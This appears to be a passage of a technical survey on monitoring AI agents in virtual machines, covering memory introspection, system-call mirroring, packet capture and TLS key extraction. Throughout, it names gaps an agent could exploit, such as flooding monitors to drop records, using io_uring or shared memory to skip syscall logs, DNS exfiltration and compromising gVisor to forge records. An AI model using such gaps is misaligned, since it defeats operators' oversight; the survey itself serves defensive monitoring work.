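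*Exploring Runtime Evolution in Android* (2025) describes some of the newer tools for analyzing unknown kernels. FOSSIL uses only the connections between structures, without assuming a particular operating system. DeepMem turns a memory snapshot into a graph and uses a neural network to identify kernel objects in it. These tools mainly analyze the kernel, but an agent's conversation is in the memory of an ordinary program, which has its own data structures. Those structures can change whenever someone updates the program or its programming language.

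In *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis*, Fellicious, Reiser and Granitzer (2025) applied machine learning to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. More training data made the method work better on unfamiliar cases. The researchers also produced more than a terabyte of memory snapshots, from different software environments and operating system versions, for others to use in their research.

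### Working the structures out from source code

Definitions alone aren't enough to identify what every pointer leads to. Most kernel code is written in C, which has a generic pointer type, `void*`, that holds an address but not the type of data stored there. A tool that stops at these pointers never reaches the structures behind them. Carbone, Cui and colleagues (2009), in *Mapping Kernel Objects to Enable Systematic Integrity Checking*, found that earlier methods might reach only 28 percent of the data a kernel creates while running.

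The KOP system analyses the kernel's source code to find how the code uses each generic pointer. If the code only ever stores the address of a network buffer in a certain pointer, KOP can infer that the pointer leads to a network buffer. When a pointer could lead to several types of object, KOP compares the bytes in memory with the pattern for each type. It also uses the boundaries of the memory blocks that the kernel has allocated to recognize arrays whose size the source code doesn't give.

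KOP correctly mapped 99 percent of the dynamic data in a Windows Vista system with 63 drivers. Two tools based on it found every malicious function pointer and hidden object in ten malware samples, with no false alarms. The researchers had made one of the samples themselves. For this coverage, a developer needs the source code and has to repeat the analysis for each new kernel.

A pointer can lead to the wrong data even when a tool knows its type. Linux, for example, delays freeing the records of directory entries so that it doesn't have to coordinate with programs still reading them. A record waiting to be freed may contain a pointer to memory that the kernel has already reused. The kernel won't follow this pointer again, but a tool that follows every pointer will. The tool then treats unrelated bytes as a structure and follows more false pointers from there.

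*Tracking Rootkit Footprints with a Practical Memory Analysis System* (Cui, Peinado and colleagues, 2012) describes MAS, a system built to correct such errors before they spread. Of 848 crash dumps from real Windows machines, MAS found 95 that contained rootkits, which are malware that hides from the system's own tools. A machine with a rootkit may be more likely to crash, so this is weak evidence of how common rootkits were, but it does show that the analysis works on machines the researchers hadn't prepared. *MACE*, another system that maps kernel objects, found over 95 percent of kernel objects in tests on 100 Windows snapshots, and over 96 percent of its identifications were correct.

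KOP and MAS start from known symbols and follow pointers outward, so they can miss a structure if nothing they have reached points to it. SigGraph, which Lin, Rhee and colleagues (2011), in *SigGraph*, describe, tests every position in memory instead. It recognizes a structure by the pattern of its pointers. In a simplified example from the paper, a process record has four pointers, at bytes 0, 4, 8 and 12. If [x] means the value stored at address x, then:

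process(x) → thread([x]) and memory([x + 4]) and format([x + 8]) and process([x + 12])

In words, if a process record starts at x, then the value at x points to a thread record, the value at x + 4 points to a description of the process's memory, and so on. Each of those structures has its own pattern, which SigGraph can check in the same way. The rule follows from the definition of a process record, but SigGraph uses it in reverse. If it finds the whole pattern, it concludes that a process record starts at x.

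This conclusion is safe only if no other structure has the same pattern. Lin and colleagues worked out when a pattern is unique and found that about 12 percent of the structures in Linux were impossible to tell apart, however many pointers SigGraph followed. Most were structures that the kernel seldom uses or security tools seldom need. Empty pointers also cause problems, so SigGraph first observes a running kernel to find the fields that are often empty.

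### Learning from a trusted copy

A tool can also learn to recognize kernel data structures from a clean copy of the guest. Researchers run programs in the copy that make the kernel create many structures of one type, and note which fields stay within a fixed range of values. The tool then searches the monitored guest's memory for data that matches those ranges.

A signature of this kind is easy to evade if it depends on a field that the kernel doesn't use, because malware can change that field without ill effect. Jain and colleagues describe a way to choose better fields. Researchers put wrong values into each field of a record in the clean copy, and if the kernel crashes, they add that field to the signature. Malware that changes the field to escape detection is likely to crash the kernel too.

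The method needs no source code, but it relies on the monitored guest behaving like the copy. The tool might not have learned about a structure that appears only during unusual work, or a field that takes an unusual value.

### Running the inspection code in a second machine

The guest's kernel already contains code for listing processes. A monitor can run a clean copy of this code in a second virtual machine, so it doesn't have to trust the guest's copy. Fu and Lin first developed this approach in a system called VMST, then used it in *EXTERIOR* (2013).

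The second machine runs the same kernel version as the guest. An administrator types `ps` there, and the command asks the second machine's kernel for the process list. Whenever the kernel code reads the relevant data, the hypervisor redirects the read to the corresponding place in the guest's memory. The code runs normally, but the list it returns is the guest's. Fu and Lin write an ordinary program P as code C working on user data and kernel data:

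P = C(D_user, D_kernel)

The outside version keeps the code and user data from the trusted machine and replaces the kernel data with the guest's, marked with a prime:

P_out = C(D_user, D′_kernel)

The code already contains the offsets, so nobody has to write them down. But the hypervisor has to choose what to redirect. The kernel's stack and locks have to stay in the trusted machine. The stack keeps track of the functions the kernel is running, and the code would lose that record if the stack were redirected. Most system calls need no redirection. When Fu and Lin traced a command that changes a kernel setting, only 4 of its 57 system calls needed it.

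EXTERIOR also redirects writes, so an administrator can stop a process or remove a kernel module in the guest without having an account there. Redirecting writes could let an operator stop an agent's process without shutting down the guest, though a monitor that only observes doesn't need this ability.

Reading a file's details can make the kernel change data, such as the time of last access. If such changes stay in the second machine, its view of the guest gradually diverges from the guest's actual state. Jain and colleagues also note that this approach can't recover data that is only on disk, including pages the kernel has moved out of memory.

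Their broader criticism is that every technique they surveyed assumes at some point that the guest's operating system is behaving normally. Software that controls the guest's kernel can plant false data for the monitor to read.

### Comparing the outside view with the inside one

Like Livewire, VMwatcher compares the process list it reconstructs from outside the guest with the one the guest's own tools produce. It does the same for files and kernel modules.

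Jiang and colleagues tested VMwatcher on more than ten Windows rootkits and a dozen Linux ones, and it exposed all of them. They describe three tests in detail:

- FU, on Windows XP, hid process 336, a file-transfer program. Windows Task Manager didn't show the process, but VMwatcher did. VMwatcher had no symbols for Windows, so it searched the whole memory for a byte pattern typical of process records. Such a search can find a record even if it is no longer in the process list.
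- Hacker Defender, also on Windows XP, hid every file with "hxdef" in its name. An antivirus program inside the guest found another rootkit's files but missed Hacker Defender's. The same program found both when it ran outside on VMwatcher's reconstruction of the disk. The difference also revealed which of the two rootkits was active.
- Adore-ng, on Linux, changed function pointers in the kernel so that `ps` omitted process 1490, a backdoor, and `ls` omitted its file. VMwatcher showed both.

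These are good results for rootkits that hide from the guest's tools, although the researchers tested known malware and gave no false alarm rate. Processes also start all the time, and one that starts after the list made inside the guest is complete but before VMwatcher reads the memory will look hidden, so a practical monitor would have to check again.

With AI agents, the comparison would mainly help detect concealment. If an agent copied a private file to an outside server without hiding the process, the two lists would match. To detect the copying, the monitor has to examine what the process is doing.

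### What a snapshot would contain for each arrangement

In a tools-only guest, a snapshot would show the running commands, their arguments, and their open files and connections. It would often include the contents of files that programs had recently read or written, because Linux keeps these in spare memory. It would also include text that a program had decrypted or was about to encrypt, as long as nothing had overwritten it. A command that began and ended between two snapshots might leave only fragments. The prompt and the model's reasoning would normally be absent, since they remain in the harness.

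Programs often receive passwords and access keys through environment variables, which are stored in the process's memory as plain text. A snapshot of that memory could show that an agent had obtained a key it shouldn't have. But anyone who stole the snapshot could use the key too, so the operator has to protect the snapshot as carefully as the guest itself.

With harness-in-guest, the snapshot would also contain the conversation. The monitor could find it by interpreting the harness's data structures, but searching for text would be easier. Harnesses usually send conversations to the model in a standard text format with recognizable field names, so the monitor could search the harness's memory for those names and read the text around them. This could produce several overlapping copies from different turns, which someone would have to put in order. The snapshot would usually also contain the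 key for calling the model, unless a proxy outside the guest supplied it.

In a model-in-guest setup, the program that serves the model handles each prompt and reply in main memory, and copies can remain after the reply is finished. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined software for running models on personal computers. Immediately after the model answered, the program's memory still held 13 or 14 readable copies of each user's prompt, consistently over three runs. The researchers captured the memory of the serving process, but a snapshot from the hypervisor would contain the same bytes unless the processor encrypted the guest's memory.

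The snapshot might also contain some of the model's weights, because software often reads them from disk into main memory before sending them to the GPU. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for the text so far in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new word. This cache is normally in GPU memory, which the snapshot doesn't cover, but some serving software moves parts of it to main memory to free up space on the GPU. Those parts would appear in the snapshot as large blocks of numbers. An analyst would need to know the model and how the software arranges its cache to interpret them, and could usually get the same text much more easily from the readable copies of the prompt.

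## How are a guest's system calls copied to an outside observer?

A memory snapshot can miss a command that starts and finishes before the next snapshot. System-call mirroring avoids this by sending an observer outside the guest a record of each request that guest programs make to their kernel.

On a 64-bit x86 processor, a program makes a system call with the SYSCALL instruction. This passes control straight to the kernel's handler, as the processor reference page *SYSCALL* describes. Intel's virtualization features have no setting that makes SYSCALL cause a VM exit, so a monitor has to turn the call into an event that does, such as an error or a breakpoint.

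### Making the call instruction fail

Pfoh, Schneider and Eckert (2011), in *Nitro*, describe a modified version of the KVM hypervisor that causes an error on purpose. The processor has a switch that enables the SYSCALL instruction, and Nitro turns it off for the guest. A system call then goes as follows:

1. A program executes SYSCALL. Because the instruction is disabled, the processor raises the error for an invalid instruction.
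2. The hypervisor has requested a VM exit for this error, so the processor switches to the hypervisor.
3. Nitro checks which instruction failed. If the program really did execute an invalid instruction, Nitro passes the error to the guest's kernel.
4. If the instruction was SYSCALL, Nitro records the call, does in software what the instruction would have done and resumes the guest at the kernel's handler.
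5. The kernel handles the call and executes SYSRET, the instruction that returns to the program. The same switch disables SYSRET, so Nitro gets a second VM exit and can read the result.

Intel's processors also support two older ways to make a system call, which a program could use to avoid the log if Nitro covered only SYSCALL. One is a software interrupt, for which the processor looks up a handler in a table of eight-byte entries. Nitro sets the table to end after the first 32 entries, at byte 32 × 8 − 1 = 255. The processor's own interrupts use those 32 entries and still work, but a system call needs a later entry and causes an error. The other is the SYSENTER instruction, which fails because Nitro puts a zero in a register it depends on.

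This method requires very little knowledge of the guest's kernel, and Pfoh and colleagues report that it works with 32-bit and 64-bit versions of both Windows and Linux. But the switch applies to every system call, so even if an operator wants to record only new network connections, each file read still causes two VM exits.

### Building a record

At the VM exit, the hypervisor can read the guest's registers. On 64-bit Linux, the register `rax` holds the call's number, and six other registers hold its arguments. Suppose a program opens a file called `README.md` for writing:

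| Register | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `rax` | 257 | The call is `openat`, which opens a file |
| `rdi` | −100 | Look for the file in the current directory |
| `rsi` | 94,208,000 | The address of the file's name |
| `rdx` | 577 | Open for writing, create the file if necessary and delete any old contents |

The monitor can read the numbers directly, but it has only an address for the name. It translates the address using the process's page tables, as it would with a memory snapshot, and copies bytes until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of the name.

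When the kernel returns, `rax` holds the result. A result of 4 means the program can now refer to the file as number 4, while −13 means the kernel refused permission. Without this second reading, a log wouldn't show whether an attempt to open a private key succeeded.

If the program then writes to the file, the new call contains the number 4 but not the file's name. The monitor has to record which file number 4 refers to in this process, or look it up in the kernel's table of open files. It also needs the process's current directory to turn `README.md` into a full path.

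Nitro identifies the process by the address of its top page table, which is in the CR3 register. The kernel may reuse that address after the process ends, so Nitro also records the first valid entry in the table. This distinguishes processes without knowledge of the kernel's data structures, but it doesn't give the process's name or ID. It also doesn't distinguish threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time and share its memory. If two threads are waiting for a call to return, the monitor needs something else, such as the address of each thread's stack, to match results to calls.

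Users of Nitro write rules for what to copy. One of Pfoh and colleagues' examples is:

`add scmon rule rax 4 rcx 0 derefstr`

Under this rule, if `rax` is 4, Nitro should treat `rcx` as an address and copy the text there. On 32-bit Linux, call 4 is `write`, so the rule would record the text that programs write. On 64-bit Linux, `write` is call 1 and the address is in `rsi`, so the rule would have to change. Such rules need much less upkeep than definitions of kernel data structures, because Linux seldom changes the numbers and arguments of existing calls.

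A record can still be wrong if a second thread changes the file name after the monitor copies it but before the kernel copies it. The log would then contain a harmless name while the kernel opened a different file. A monitor can avoid this by interrupting the kernel after the kernel has copied the name, but this requires a breakpoint inside the kernel.

### Breakpoints in kernel code

A breakpoint is a one-byte instruction that stops a program at a chosen place, normally so that programmers can find errors. A monitor can write one over the first byte of a kernel function, such as the function that opens files, and have the hypervisor request a VM exit whenever the guest reaches it. Calls that don't use this function run at full speed. The monitor needs the function's address, which it can work out from the kernel's symbols.

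DRAKVUF, an open-source malware analysis system for Xen, uses this method. *Improving the Stealthiness of Virtual Machine Introspection on Xen* (Sentanoe) describes the basic version. When the guest reaches the breakpoint, DRAKVUF restores the original byte, lets the guest execute that one instruction (a "single step") and puts the breakpoint back.

This method can miss calls if the guest has more than one virtual processor. While processor A executes the restored instruction, processor B can run the same function without hitting a breakpoint, so its call is not logged. Xen Project's *Stealthy monitoring with Xen altp2m* notes that this would seldom happen by accident but that malicious code could exploit it. The hypervisor could pause all the other virtual processors during each single step, but that slows the guest a lot. It could also emulate the instruction in software, but Xen's emulator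 was incomplete and could make the guest unstable.

Xen's developers solved the problem in 2015 with a feature called altp2m, which gives one guest several alternative sets of second-level page tables. Each virtual processor can switch between them independently. Suppose the function is in guest page 600:

| | Normal tables | Monitoring tables |
|---|---|---|
| Guest page 600 leads to | Real page 3,000 | Real page 8,500 |
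| What that page contains | The original code | A copy with a breakpoint |

Both virtual processors normally use the monitoring tables. When processor A hits the breakpoint, DRAKVUF records the call, switches A to the normal tables for one instruction, and then switches it back. Processor B keeps using the monitoring tables while this happens, so it can't run the function without hitting the breakpoint.

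The same switch hides the breakpoint from software in the guest, such as the Windows check for changes to its own kernel. If any of this software tries to read page 600, a VM exit occurs, and DRAKVUF switches that processor to the normal tables so that the software reads the original code.

Hiding the copy itself is harder. DRAKVUF gives it an address beyond the end of the guest's ordinary memory, and redirects any read or write there to an empty page. In 2018 Sentanoe found two flaws in this disguise. The empty page contained zeros, but on a real computer, reading from memory that doesn't exist gives all ones. All the copies also shared one empty page, so when Sentanoe wrote the letter A at one address, it appeared at another. To find the right addresses, Sentanoe's test program used DRAKVUF's debugging information, which an intruder wouldn't normally have. Sentanoe then made DRAKVUF fill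 the page with ones and discard anything written to it.

Malware analysts need to hide breakpoints because some malware stops working when it detects monitoring. A company that tells its agents it monitors them may care less about hiding breakpoints, but it still needs the alternative tables to avoid missing calls on guests with several processors.

Instead of breakpoints, a monitor could use the second-level tables to make the page non-executable. But a page often contains several functions, so the guest would cause many VM exits unrelated to the call of interest.

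### The same method on AMD and Arm processors

DRAKVUF's method relies on two features of Intel processors. One causes a VM exit after a single instruction, and the other lets the hypervisor allow a guest to execute a page but not read it. AMD's second-level tables combine the read and execute permissions, and AMD processors had no equivalent of the single-step feature in 2023, when Dangl, Sentanoe and Reiser looked for a substitute in *Retrofitting AMD x86 processors with active virtual machine introspection capabilities*.

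Dangl and colleagues used the trap flag, an ordinary debugging feature. When this flag is on, the processor raises an exception after each instruction, and the hypervisor can request a VM exit for that exception. Because the flag is in one of the guest's registers, guest software could notice it or turn it off. The monitor therefore watches for the instructions that save and load this register and corrects the values they use. When they tested this with a small program that read the flag, the flag appeared to be off. Their prototype doesn't handle a guest program that changes the flag itself during a single step.

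To measure the slowdown, they timed 1,000 calls to `getpid`, a system call that only returns the process's number, with and without a breakpoint on it. The breakpoint raised the total time from 222 to 73,002 microseconds on an Intel laptop processor, or about 73 microseconds per call. On a similar AMD processor, it raised the total from 162 to 136,180 microseconds, or about 136 per call.

`getpid` is close to a worst case because the kernel has almost nothing to do. Dangl and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks on the AMD machine, monitoring one kind of call in each:

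| What the benchmark does | Call with a breakpoint | Rate without monitoring | Rate with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes very short system calls | `getpid` | 17,758,288 per second | 7,435 per second |
| Sends data through a pipe | `write` | 2,639,602 per second | 7,472 per second |
| Creates processes | `clone` | 18,050 per second | 3,548 per second |
| Starts programs | `execve` | 5,168 per second | 1,880 per second |
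| Passes data between two processes | `pipe` | 259,947 per second | 261,195 per second |

With monitoring, `getpid` and `write` both take about 134 microseconds per call, although `write` does more work, because the breakpoint accounts for almost all of that time. The last benchmark makes the monitored call only once, at the start, so it doesn't slow down. An operator could therefore record every new program and network connection with little slowdown, but recording every small read and write would slow the guest considerably.

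Much of this overhead comes from passing each event to a separate monitoring program. A breakpoint in the kernel affects every process, so a monitoring program that follows only one has to discard events from the others. Taubmann and Reiser reduced the overhead of following a chosen process by a factor of 18 by processing events inside the Xen hypervisor first. *Live system call trace reconstruction on Linux* (2022) presents a method that doesn't interrupt the guest, and reports that it is as accurate as a dedicated system-call tracer and doesn't slow the traced program.

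In *Hiding in the Shadows* (2018), Proskurin, Lengyel and colleagues brought DRAKVUF to Arm processors, using Xen's alternative tables and their own substitute for single-stepping.

### A separate kernel that reports its calls

gVisor, the separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program, can record system calls without any VM exits of this kind. It is not a hypervisor in the strict sense, and gVisor's documentation calls it an "application kernel". When a program in the sandbox calls `getpid`, gVisor looks up the number in its own list of processes and returns it, and the host's kernel receives no corresponding call. By default, gVisor intercepts calls using a feature of the host's Linux kernel. It can use KVM instead, but even then there is no separate guest kernel.

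Since 2022, gVisor has been able to send a record of each system call to a monitoring program outside the sandbox. pkg.go.dev's *seccheck* (2025) lists 973 points in gVisor's code that can produce a record, most of them at the start or end of a system call. Raw records contain the call's number and its arguments as plain numbers. For many calls, gVisor can also produce a record with named fields, including file names that gVisor has already read from the program's memory. The monitoring program can request extra details, such as the full path of an open file.

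In one example there, a shell starts the command `sleep 5`. The log shows `bash`, process 1, creating process 110. Process 110 then makes a call to run `/bin/sleep` with the argument 5, but it still appears in the log as `bash` because the new program hasn't replaced the shell yet. The next record is a raw one for call 35, which makes a program wait. Its arguments are two long numbers, the addresses of the requested time and of a place to store any time left over. The records don't include the contents of those addresses, so the 5 appears only in the earlier record.

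This is much easier than reconstructing the same facts from registers and memory. gVisor's developers now advertise it for AI agents, and their *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* lists the call records among the ways to detect intrusion and tampering. An agent with administrator rights in the sandbox doesn't control gVisor, because gVisor only imitates those rights for the programs inside.

The records still come from the sandbox's own kernel, so an agent that found a flaw in gVisor and took control of it could send false records. gVisor's developers instruct people who write monitoring programs to assume that an attacker already controls the part of gVisor that sends the records, and to check every field. Each sandbox has its own connection to the monitor, so a compromised sandbox can't interfere with the records of others.

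### Sending tracing programs into the guest

TeleBPF, which Hori and Kourai introduced in 2025, is a compromise between monitoring inside and outside the guest. It runs the monitoring tool outside but places small eBPF tracing programs in the guest's kernel to do the recording. Hori and Kourai designed it for cloud companies whose customers might not want the company to read all of a guest's memory (*Safe and Transparent Monitoring of VMs with Injected eBPF Programs*). The guest's kernel checks each tracing program before running it and can limit what the program does.

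Existing eBPF tools can use TeleBPF without modification. When a tool makes a system call to load a tracing program, TeleBPF intercepts the call and sends it to a helper program in the guest, the proxy, which makes the same call and returns the result. The tracing program then writes its records to a buffer in the guest's memory, and TeleBPF makes that buffer directly readable from outside the guest. TeleBPF finds the buffer by translating the address of each page using the proxy's page tables.

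Hori and Kourai tested TeleBPF with Sysmon for Linux, a Microsoft tool that records new processes, file writes and network connections. Sysmon ran outside the guest, loaded 19 tracing programs into it and correctly recorded commands they ran there. They had to switch off Sysmon's network monitoring because TeleBPF didn't yet support the necessary calls. An operator would need network monitoring to see where an agent sent data.

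Sysmon started 54 percent faster through TeleBPF than inside the guest, and collected records 13 percent faster. Hori and Kourai attribute both gains to running Sysmon outside the guest, where it avoids virtualization overhead. The startup figure may be too favourable. Most of the individual calls took longer through TeleBPF, and a large saving on one call came mainly from a few extremely slow runs inside the guest. Without those runs, the saving fell from 11.3 to 1.4 milliseconds. Neither percentage measures how much the tracing slows the guest's other programs.

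TeleBPF's main weakness for monitoring an AI agent is that it depends on the guest's kernel and the proxy not being compromised. Hori and Kourai keep the monitored programs in a container inside the guest so that they can't tamper with either one. This is reasonable if the agent stays in the container. If it becomes administrator of the whole guest, TeleBPF is as vulnerable as ordinary in-guest monitoring.

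### One command as a sequence of calls

Suppose an agent runs `git clone https://git.example/tool` in the folder `/home/agent` to download a repository, a project folder with its history. The table below shows a simplified version of the records a monitor would get. A real download makes many more calls, for example to load software libraries and look up the server's address. The first call in the table, `clone`, is Linux's call for creating a process and is unrelated to Git's command of the same name.

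| Process | Call and number | What the monitor copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700, `bash` | `clone`, 56 | | New process 901 |
| 901, `bash` | `execve`, 59 | `/usr/bin/git` with its arguments | Success |
| 901, `git` | `mkdir`, 83 | `tool` | Success |
| 901, `git` | `clone`, 56 | | New process 902 |
| 902, `git` | `execve`, 59 | `git-remote-https` and the web address | Success |
| 902, `git-remote-https` | `connect`, 42 | 203.0.113.10, port 443 | Success |
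| 902, `git-remote-https` | `read`, 0 | Encrypted data | 4,096 bytes |
| 901, `git` | `chdir`, 80 | `tool` | Success |
| 901, `git` | `openat`, 257 | `README.md`, for writing | File number 4 |
| 901, `git` | `write`, 1 | File number 4 and the text | 1,250 bytes |
| 901, `git` | `exit_group`, 231 | Exit code 0 | Doesn't return |

The records show that Git used a second program for the network connection, so a monitor that followed only process 901 would miss the server's address. They also show that `README.md` went into `/home/agent/tool` because the process had changed to that folder first.

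Suppose the agent next runs the repository's build script, which reads the agent's private keys and connects to a second server. The system-call records would include the key file's name and the server's address, but the harness log would include them only if the script printed them.

### Copying a call or holding it

Mirroring copies a call and lets it continue. A monitor could instead hold the call until a person or program approves it. In the example, holding `connect` could prevent the download, while copying it would only reveal that the download had begun.

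The hypervisor can hold a call because the guest's virtual processor has already stopped at the VM exit. According to KVM-VMI, a project that began as an improved version of Nitro, the guest is paused at every trapped system call. With Nitro's method, the hypervisor could refuse a call by returning an error to the program instead of entering the guest's kernel.

However, a stopped virtual processor can't run anything else. If the guest has only one, holding a single call freezes every program in it. This may be acceptable while an automatic rule checks an address against a list, but a person might take minutes to decide, and by then network connections could have timed out. An operator who wants human approval would do better to ask for it in the harness, before the command starts, or at a network proxy that can delay one connection without stopping the guest. Tracekit Box decides on outbound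 connections at the guest's boundary in this way.

gVisor's outside monitor receives copies. According to InfoQ (2022), gVisor sends the message to Falco, a security tool that checks it against a set of rules, after dispatching the call. After an initial greeting, the monitor only reads from the connection, so it has no way to send back a refusal. Voznika (2022), in *Threat Detection in gVisor*, gives the example of an attacker who takes over a web server, writes a script and makes it executable. The monitor recognizes that a web server shouldn't do this, and can alert the security team or shut down the container. By then the script is already executable, but the attacker may not have run it yet.

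Code inside gVisor can refuse a system call by returning an error when it receives the call's record. But that decision would depend on the program that gVisor's developers advise monitors not to trust.

Copying can also delay a program if the monitor falls behind. gVisor tries to send each record a set number of times. If every attempt fails, it drops the record and adds it to a count of dropped records. Allowing more attempts leaves fewer gaps in the log but can slow the monitored program considerably. An agent could cause gaps by flooding the monitor with harmless calls, though the count would show that records were missing.

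### What the records leave out

A program needs no system call to calculate, so the records can omit the most important part of its work. If an agent's script reads a file of passwords, encrypts it and saves the result, the records include the reading and the writing but not the encryption. Someone could compare the data read with the data written and guess what happened. If the script instead trained a small model or searched for a way to break a password, it might calculate for hours and leave almost no records.

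A program can also change a file without making a system call for each change. It can map the file into its memory with a few system calls, then read and edit it like ordinary memory. The kernel later saves the changes to disk. The log records that the program mapped the file and whether it requested write access, but not which parts it read or what it changed.

Two programs can also exchange messages through shared memory without making system calls. In TeleBPF, monitoring tools read their records from a shared buffer this way, so intercepting system calls wasn't enough to forward the data. Hori and Kourai considered trapping each memory access but rejected the idea because it would have been much too slow.

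Linux also has a newer feature, io_uring, that lets a program put file and network requests in memory it shares with the kernel and submit them all with one system call. In one mode, the kernel checks for new requests itself, so the program can submit them without a call. A monitor that records only system calls could then miss the opening of a file. Breakpoints in the kernel functions that carry out these requests help, because the kernel uses many of the same functions however a request arrives. An operator who controls the guest's kernel can also turn io_uring off.

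## What do network packets and disk writes add?

A program can avoid many system calls by using io_uring or shared memory, but it still needs a network card to send data to another computer and a disk to save a file permanently. In most guests, both devices are virtual and run as software on the host, where a monitor can copy every packet and disk request.

### The path of a packet

Guests on KVM commonly use a virtual network card called virtio-net. Guides by Red Hat and Oracle explain how a packet leaves the guest:

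1. The guest's network driver puts the packet in a queue, in memory that the guest shares with the host.
2. The driver writes to a "doorbell" address. This causes a VM exit and alerts the host.
3. Software on the host takes the packet from the queue. In a simple setup this is QEMU, an ordinary program that imitates the guest's devices. In a faster one, it is a part of the host's kernel called vhost-net.
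4. The packet goes through a tap device, a network interface that exists only in software, to a software switch such as Open vSwitch.
5. The switch sends the packet to another guest on the same host or to the physical network card.

A monitor at the tap device captures one guest's traffic, while a monitor at the switch can capture the traffic of every guest on the host, including packets between two guests, which never reach the physical card. Open vSwitch's *Basic Configuration* describes a switch with a physical card, `eth0`, and two tap devices, `tap0` and `tap1`. One command makes the switch copy all traffic to `tap1`, where a monitoring program or a second virtual machine can read it.

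Cloud customers don't control the host's switch, but some can pay their provider to copy packets for them. AWS's *What is Traffic Mirroring?* describes a service that copies packets at a virtual machine's network interface. AWS wraps each copy in another packet that carries a number identifying the monitoring session, so one monitor can receive copies from many machines and tell them apart.

### Full capture and flow records

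Full packet capture keeps the packets themselves, while a flow record keeps only a summary of a connection. The fields in AWS's *Flow log records* include the two addresses, the two port numbers, the protocol, the number of packets and bytes, and the start and end times. The addresses, ports and protocol together form the "five-tuple", which identifies a connection.

If an agent downloads a one-gigabyte file, full capture takes slightly more than a gigabyte of storage, while a flow record takes perhaps a hundred bytes. Full capture lets an investigator later answer questions that nobody thought of at the time, but copying everything puts a load on the network. AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations* gives the example of a machine that receives one gigabit per second and sends one gigabit per second, and so has to handle four gigabits per second when copying is on. If the total exceeds the machine's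 limit, AWS drops the copies first, so an agent could create gaps in the capture by generating a lot of traffic.

AWS's *Flow log limitations* lists several kinds of traffic that flow records omit, including queries to Amazon's DNS server, which looks up the addresses of websites. A program can send out data by hiding it in the names it looks up. The records also omit requests to 169.254.169.254, where a cloud machine gets information about itself, often including temporary access keys. AWS's packet copying omits these requests too, so a customer who relied on the two services wouldn't see an agent fetch such a key. An operator that runs its own hypervisor can avoid both gaps by copying packets at the tap device.

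### What encryption hides

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption protocol behind addresses that start with `https`. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on a secret, and they then encrypt what they send with keys derived from it. An observer can still see the computers' IP addresses, the timing and the approximate amount of data. The website's name is usually visible too, because the client normally sends it unencrypted during the handshake.

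VMRay, a company that makes malware analysis software, gives the example of an Excel document that downloads a malicious program. Without decrypting the traffic, an analyst would know the domain and the size of the download, but not the exact web address or what the program was.

Companies used to decrypt traffic to their own servers by giving the monitor a copy of the server's private key. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Wells and colleagues, 2025) explains that TLS 1.3 interferes with this method because it provides forward secrecy, which protects past connections even if someone later takes over the server. The old method would seldom help with agents anyway, because the servers they contact usually belong to someone else.

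The operator can send the guest's traffic through a proxy that makes two encrypted connections, one to the guest and one to the website. The proxy decrypts each message, reads it and encrypts it again for the other side. To impersonate the website, it creates its own certificate for that site, and the operator sets up the guest to trust the proxy's certificates. This is easy for a company that builds the guest's disk image. If the proxy is the guest's only route to the internet, an agent that removes the proxy's certificate from the guest loses its connection. The proxy can also block a request after reading it.

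Some programs accept only a particular certificate for a site and stop working behind a proxy. The guest also relies on the proxy to check the real website's certificate, so a proxy that does this poorly could connect the guest to an impostor. The proxy handles passwords and private documents in readable form, and anyone who steals its signing key can impersonate any website to the guests that trust that key.

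**Keys from guest memory.** The hypervisor can instead leave the connection intact and read the secret from the guest's memory. Taubmann, Frädrich and colleagues (2016), in *TLSkex*, did this for the versions of TLS then in use, in which each side sends a "change cipher spec" message when it is ready to encrypt:

1. A program on the host inspects the guest's packets. When it recognizes the server's reply in a handshake, TLSkex holds that packet and searches the guest's tables of open files for the process with the same addresses and ports.
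2. TLSkex starts tracking changes to that process's memory and releases the packet.
3. The guest calculates the secret and sends its "change cipher spec" message. TLSkex holds this packet while it copies the pages that have changed.
4. A search program later goes through the copied pages and tries each 48-byte sequence as the secret. It decrypts a recorded message with the resulting key and checks the message's authentication code. If the code matches, it has found the secret.

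Trying every sequence would be slow, so TLSkex first counts the ones in each. The secret has 48 × 8 = 384 bits and looks random, so about 192 of them should be ones. The probability that the count is within 16 of this is:

P(176 ≤ ones ≤ 208) = Σ C(384, j) / 2³⁸⁴ ≈ 0.9, summing over j from 176 to 208

Here C(384, j) is the number of ways to choose which j bits are ones. Ordinary data is seldom this balanced, and in Taubmann and colleagues' tests only about 2 to 4 percent of the sequences were in this range. If the search fails, TLSkex widens the range and tries again.

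The Apache web server had 72,090 pages of memory in these tests, but TLSkex needed to copy only 26 and found the secret in 30 milliseconds. Across four programs, it held each of the two handshake packets for 0.4 to 4.4 milliseconds. Reading all the memory of a one-gigabyte guest took 2.4 seconds, which would noticeably delay every new connection. The figures for the four programs come from single runs, so they show only the rough size of the delay.

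Like other introspection tools, TLSkex assumes that the guest's kernel has not been compromised. It also fails if a program does its encryption in a separate process or disguises the secret in memory. TLS 1.3, which came out two years later, derives several secrets in stages and no longer relies on the "change cipher spec" message, so the trigger and the search would need to change.

The search is easier if the encryption library is known. *Limitless HTTP in an HTTPS World* (2018) reports that OpenSSL stored the secret next to a recognizable version number, and that a simple pattern search found every such secret in a snapshot within seconds. *Peering into the Depths of TLS Traffic in Real Time* (Caragea, 2015) describes a method that works even when the library and the guest's operating system are unknown. For SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to remote computers, Granitzer and colleagues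 describe SSHKex, which pauses the guest twice per session to get the keys.

The loss of privacy is serious because the guest's users may have no sign that anyone is reading their traffic. Bitdefender, the company behind Caragea's method, warned that it lets a third party eavesdrop on encrypted connections to a virtual machine. Taubmann and colleagues argue that cloud customers should acknowledge that such monitoring may happen, and they argue that the provider should have to justify it. An operator must also protect the stored keys, since anyone with a key and the captured packets can read the whole connection.

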